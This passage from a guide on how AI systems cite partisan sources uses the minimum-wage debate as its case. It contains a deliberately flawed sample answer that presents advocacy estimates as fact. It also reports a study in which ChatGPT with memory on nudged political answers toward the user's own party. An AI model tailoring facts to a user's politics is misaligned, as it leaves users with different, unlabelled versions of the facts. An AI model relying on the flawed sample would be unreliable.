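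David Neumark, an economist at the University of California, Irvine, also presents *Is Minimum Wage A Dead End?*, a video from the Hoover Institution, a conservative think tank. That is no reason to doubt his research, but an assistant that cited both papers and the video as three separate authorities would make one economist's view look like a consensus.

### A flawed answer

The following invented answer is 121 words long. Its figures all come from real pages, and the letters mark its faults.

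> The federal minimum wage has been $7.25 an hour since 2009. Raising it would give 22 million workers a raise. (A) However, EPI research shows that it would destroy 5 million jobs, (B) and the nonpartisan Congressional Budget Office confirms that employment would fall. (C) Supporters claim that a higher minimum wage would reduce poverty, (D) but a new study points out that it actually hurts workers in poor families. (E) Nearly three-quarters of economists oppose a $15 minimum wage. (F) Many people think that $7.25 is unfair, while others worry about small businesses. (G) Conservative experts prefer the Earned Income Tax Credit, which helps poor families without costing jobs. (H) Overall, a modest increase might help some workers, but a large one would do more harm than good. (I)

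### A corrected answer

> The federal minimum wage has been $7.25 an hour since 2009. Whether to raise it depends partly on how high it would go and partly on how you weigh better pay for many workers against lost jobs for some. In 2023 the nonpartisan Congressional Budget Office studied an increase to $17 by 2029. It estimated that most of the 8.9 million workers who would otherwise earn less than that would get a raise. It also estimated that about 400,000 fewer people would be in poverty and about 700,000 fewer would have jobs, though the job losses could be close to zero or more than 1.4 million. Economists disagree about how past increases affected jobs. Many studies find little or no effect, while many others find substantial losses. A newer proposal would raise the minimum to $25. The Employment Policies Institute, which has taken money from restaurants and campaigns against such increases,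 forecasts that this would eliminate 5 million jobs. I found no official estimate to compare with this. The choice also depends on who should pay. The Economic Policy Institute, a progressive think tank with some union funding, wants employers to pay more because it says wages have fallen behind productivity. The economist David Neumark, in a video for the conservative Hoover Institution, prefers the Earned Income Tax Credit, which taxpayers fund, because he says it reaches poor families more reliably.

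| Mark | Fault | Change |
|---|---|---|
| A | States the Economic Policy Institute's forecast for the $17 bill as a fact about any increase | Uses the official figure and gives the wage and year |
| B | "EPI" could be either institute, and the forecast is for $25 | Gives the full name, the stake and the proposal |
| C | "Confirms" suggests that the office supports the 5 million figure | Gives the office's own, much smaller estimate and its range |
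| D | Turns an official estimate into one side's "claim" | Credits the poverty figure to the office |
| E | Lets one unnamed study stand for a divided literature, and "points out" endorses it | Describes the disagreement |
| F | Hides that an opponent of increases ran the poll | Leaves the poll out |
| G | Doesn't say who thinks so or why | Names a supporter and an opponent and gives their reasons |
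| H | States an argument from Hoover's video as fact | Credits it to Neumark and names the think tank |
| I | Presents a value judgement as a conclusion from evidence | Says what the choice depends on |

The first five faults matter most because together they make the case against an increase look far stronger than it is. A reader would think an official body had endorsed an estimate of 5 million lost jobs, when it had estimated a seventh of that for a different bill.

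Leaving out the Neumark and Wohl paper is debatable, since it is recent and relevant. But if an answer has room for only one study, that study would have to come from one side of the dispute. If the user asked about the research, the assistant should name this paper along with good studies that found little effect.

The corrected answer has 225 words, 86% more than the flawed one, and takes about half a minute longer to read. Describing the three partisan sources takes only 27 words, and the range for job losses takes 13. Cutting the poll, the sentence about "many people" and the verdict saved 40. Most of the extra length comes from saying which proposal each number belongs to and giving each side's reasons, with 25 words for one side and 30 for the other. If the answer had to be shorter and the user hadn't asked about the $25 proposal, the paragraph on it could be cut, leaving 186 words.

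### Two sentences, or no screen

A user who asks for two sentences has a right to a short answer, but cutting the corrected version down by removing its source descriptions would bring back the original faults. It's better to remove the partisan sources altogether and keep the one that needs the least explanation:

> In 2023 the Congressional Budget Office estimated that raising the federal minimum wage to $17 by 2029 would leave about 400,000 fewer people in poverty but 700,000 fewer employed, though the job figure is very uncertain. Whether the increase is worthwhile depends on how you weigh better pay for most low-wage workers against lost jobs for some.

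This answer omits the advocates' own arguments and relies heavily on one forecaster. Both limitations are acceptable in a two-sentence answer, as long as the assistant reports the gain as well as the loss.

Spoken answers need to identify sources differently because listeners can't open a link or reread a name. "Economic Policy Institute" and "Employment Policies Institute" sound almost the same, and both shorten to "EPI." The assistant should put the description before the name and both before the claim, as radio writers usually do, so that listeners know whose claim it is before they hear it. For example, it could say, "A group that has taken money from restaurants, the Employment Policies Institute, forecasts five million lost jobs." The assistant should also use fewer figures than it would in writing and offer to send the sources to the user's phone.

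### Summarising one advocacy report

Suppose a user uploads the Economic Policy Institute's analysis of the $17 bill and asks for a summary. The user wants to know what the document says and may have chosen it knowing who wrote it. An unrequested rebuttal would be annoying, and a long one might crowd out the summary. But if the assistant writes "22.2 million workers would get a raise", it presents the institute's forecast as its own, and someone may paste that sentence into a briefing without the report attached.

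A reasonable compromise is to summarise the report faithfully, attribute its claims to the institute and add one clause about the institute's position. The assistant should also mention a gap that would change how readers understand the main finding. The four key numbers at the top of the analysis cover workers affected and wages gained, but not jobs lost, so the assistant can add one sentence, such as "These headline figures don't include job losses, which the Congressional Budget Office expects." It can then offer a comparison with other estimates. It should treat a report from the Employment Policies Institute the same way, for instance by mentioning the workers who would keep their jobs and earn more.

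### When only partisan groups have the data

The corrected answer includes the 5 million forecast because the $25 proposal is under debate and the Congressional Budget Office's public calculator stops at $17. Leaving the forecast out would protect users from a doubtful number, but they may well see it elsewhere without a label. Including it gives it some credibility, even with a label. On balance, the assistant should include the forecast, explain that it comes from a model rather than a count of actual job losses, and say that it found no independent figure.

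The assistant can also compare the group's past estimates with official ones. For a $15 minimum wage in Pennsylvania, the state's Independent Fiscal Office estimated 15,600 lost jobs, while the Employment Policies Institute's figure was as high as 85,779, according to the Commonwealth Foundation. The institute's figure is 5.5 times the official one. The assistant shouldn't divide the 5 million by 5.5, because the Pennsylvania estimates come from different years and the official one excludes job losses among tipped workers. But the comparison is a good reason to treat the institute's forecasts as high-end estimates.

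Data from both sides are more useful than data from one. If the two institutes ever published similar estimates of job losses using different models, an assistant could have a good deal of confidence in those estimates.

### An advocate's own assistant

A union or a restaurant association may want an assistant on its website that argues its case. OpenAI gives developers "broad latitude" for this sort of thing, on the theory that businesses with overly restrictive rules will lose customers in an open market. That theory works poorly for advocacy, because someone who visits a campaign's website isn't comparing assistants and may never find out what this one left out.

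Organisations have always been free to publish one-sided leaflets, and an assistant that always presented the opposing case would be useless to them. But readers know who published a leaflet, while they may expect an assistant to be neutral. The organisation should therefore say at the start of the conversation that the assistant belongs to it and argues for one side. The assistant can then choose its arguments freely, but it shouldn't misstate facts or present the organisation's estimates as independent research. If a user asks whether other estimates exist, it should say yes.

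A website's name doesn't always show who runs it. If the Employment Policies Institute put an assistant on its site MinimumWage.com, visitors could easily mistake the assistant for a reference service.

### Many parties, doubtful statistics

In a country with eight parties, dividing sources into left and right will misrepresent some of them, and giving each party equal room makes an answer long and repetitive. Three parties might support a higher minimum wage, one to reduce poverty, another to reduce spending on benefits, and a third to discourage employers from hiring migrants. The assistant should organise the answer by position and reason, and name the parties that hold each one. The parties' own programmes are the best source for both. Even a party with a tiny vote share deserves a mention if its reason is distinct.

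Official statistics raise a harder problem, because an assistant normally states them as plain fact. For several years from 2007, Argentina's government published inflation figures that were far too low, and economists who collected prices from online shops measured much higher inflation. When there is good evidence that a government has manipulated a figure, the assistant should attribute the figure to the government in the same sentence and include an independent measure. An opposition politician's complaint isn't enough evidence on its own. The assistant should doubt only the affected statistics, since a government that manipulates inflation figures may still count births correctly.

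### Should sources vary with the user's politics?

Assistants that remember earlier conversations may already be adjusting their political answers without being asked. Princeton researchers tested this with 160 ChatGPT users in Texas, Ohio, Michigan, Iowa and Maine from 31 October to 3 November 2026, just before the midterm elections. The Center for Information Technology Policy's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026) describes the preliminary results.

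Participants installed a browser extension that asked ChatGPT questions through their own accounts. The questions covered Senate candidates' positions, the current administration, local election news and whom to vote for. The extension asked each question four times, twice with memory on and twice with it off. ChatGPT rarely gives the same answer twice, so the researchers used the two answers without memory to measure how much its answers vary by chance. Two AI judges, one from Anthropic and one from OpenAI, rated every answer from −3 (favours the Democratic side) to +3 (favours the Republican side) without knowing whether memory was on.

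An answer with memory and one without it differed in slant by 0.12 standard deviations more than two answers without memory did (*p* < 0.001), or about 0.1 points on the seven-point scale. Answers with memory also moved 0.10 standard deviations, or roughly 0.08 points, towards the participant's own party (*p* < 0.05). ChatGPT told people how to vote in only 2 of 576 answers to requests for voting advice.

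The effect is small, and the evidence for its direction is weaker than the evidence that memory changes answers at all. But each participant got answers both with and without memory, so differences between Democrats and Republicans in what they usually ask can't explain the result. A constant slant in the judges' ratings would also mostly cancel out. The study covered only one assistant, and most of its questions were about candidates and elections rather than policy.

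The Princeton researchers found no substantial difference in the sources or tone of the answers, so the slant seems to come from what ChatGPT emphasised. An audit that only counted links would have missed it. Hagar, by contrast, found that a note saying the user was a Republican moved models' citations to the right. This may be because Hagar's note stated the user's party outright, while ChatGPT had only what real users had mentioned in past conversations.

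There is a reasonable argument for choosing different sources for different users. People are more willing to accept an unwelcome fact from their own side, so a conservative might believe a poverty estimate more readily if a conservative economist accepted it. A restaurant owner and a cashier also have different practical questions about the minimum wage, and an assistant that ignored this would be less helpful to both.

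The argument against personalising the answer is that the owner could hear only about the job losses and the cashier only about the fall in poverty, without either knowing that the other got different facts. The assistant may also have guessed their politics wrongly. OpenAI's 2025 rules let personalisation in ChatGPT override only "guidelines", the lowest-ranking instructions, and a user's history is enough to do so without an explicit request.

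An assistant should give both users the same factual findings, with the same ranges and source descriptions, and the main reasons on each side. It can vary the examples, and it can add a source the user is likely to trust if that source supports a finding already in the answer. If a user asks for conservative or progressive sources, the assistant should provide them and say that the selection is one-sided. A developer can test this by changing only the user's politics in the assistant's memory, asking the same question again, and checking whether any finding disappears or moves from the first paragraph to the last.
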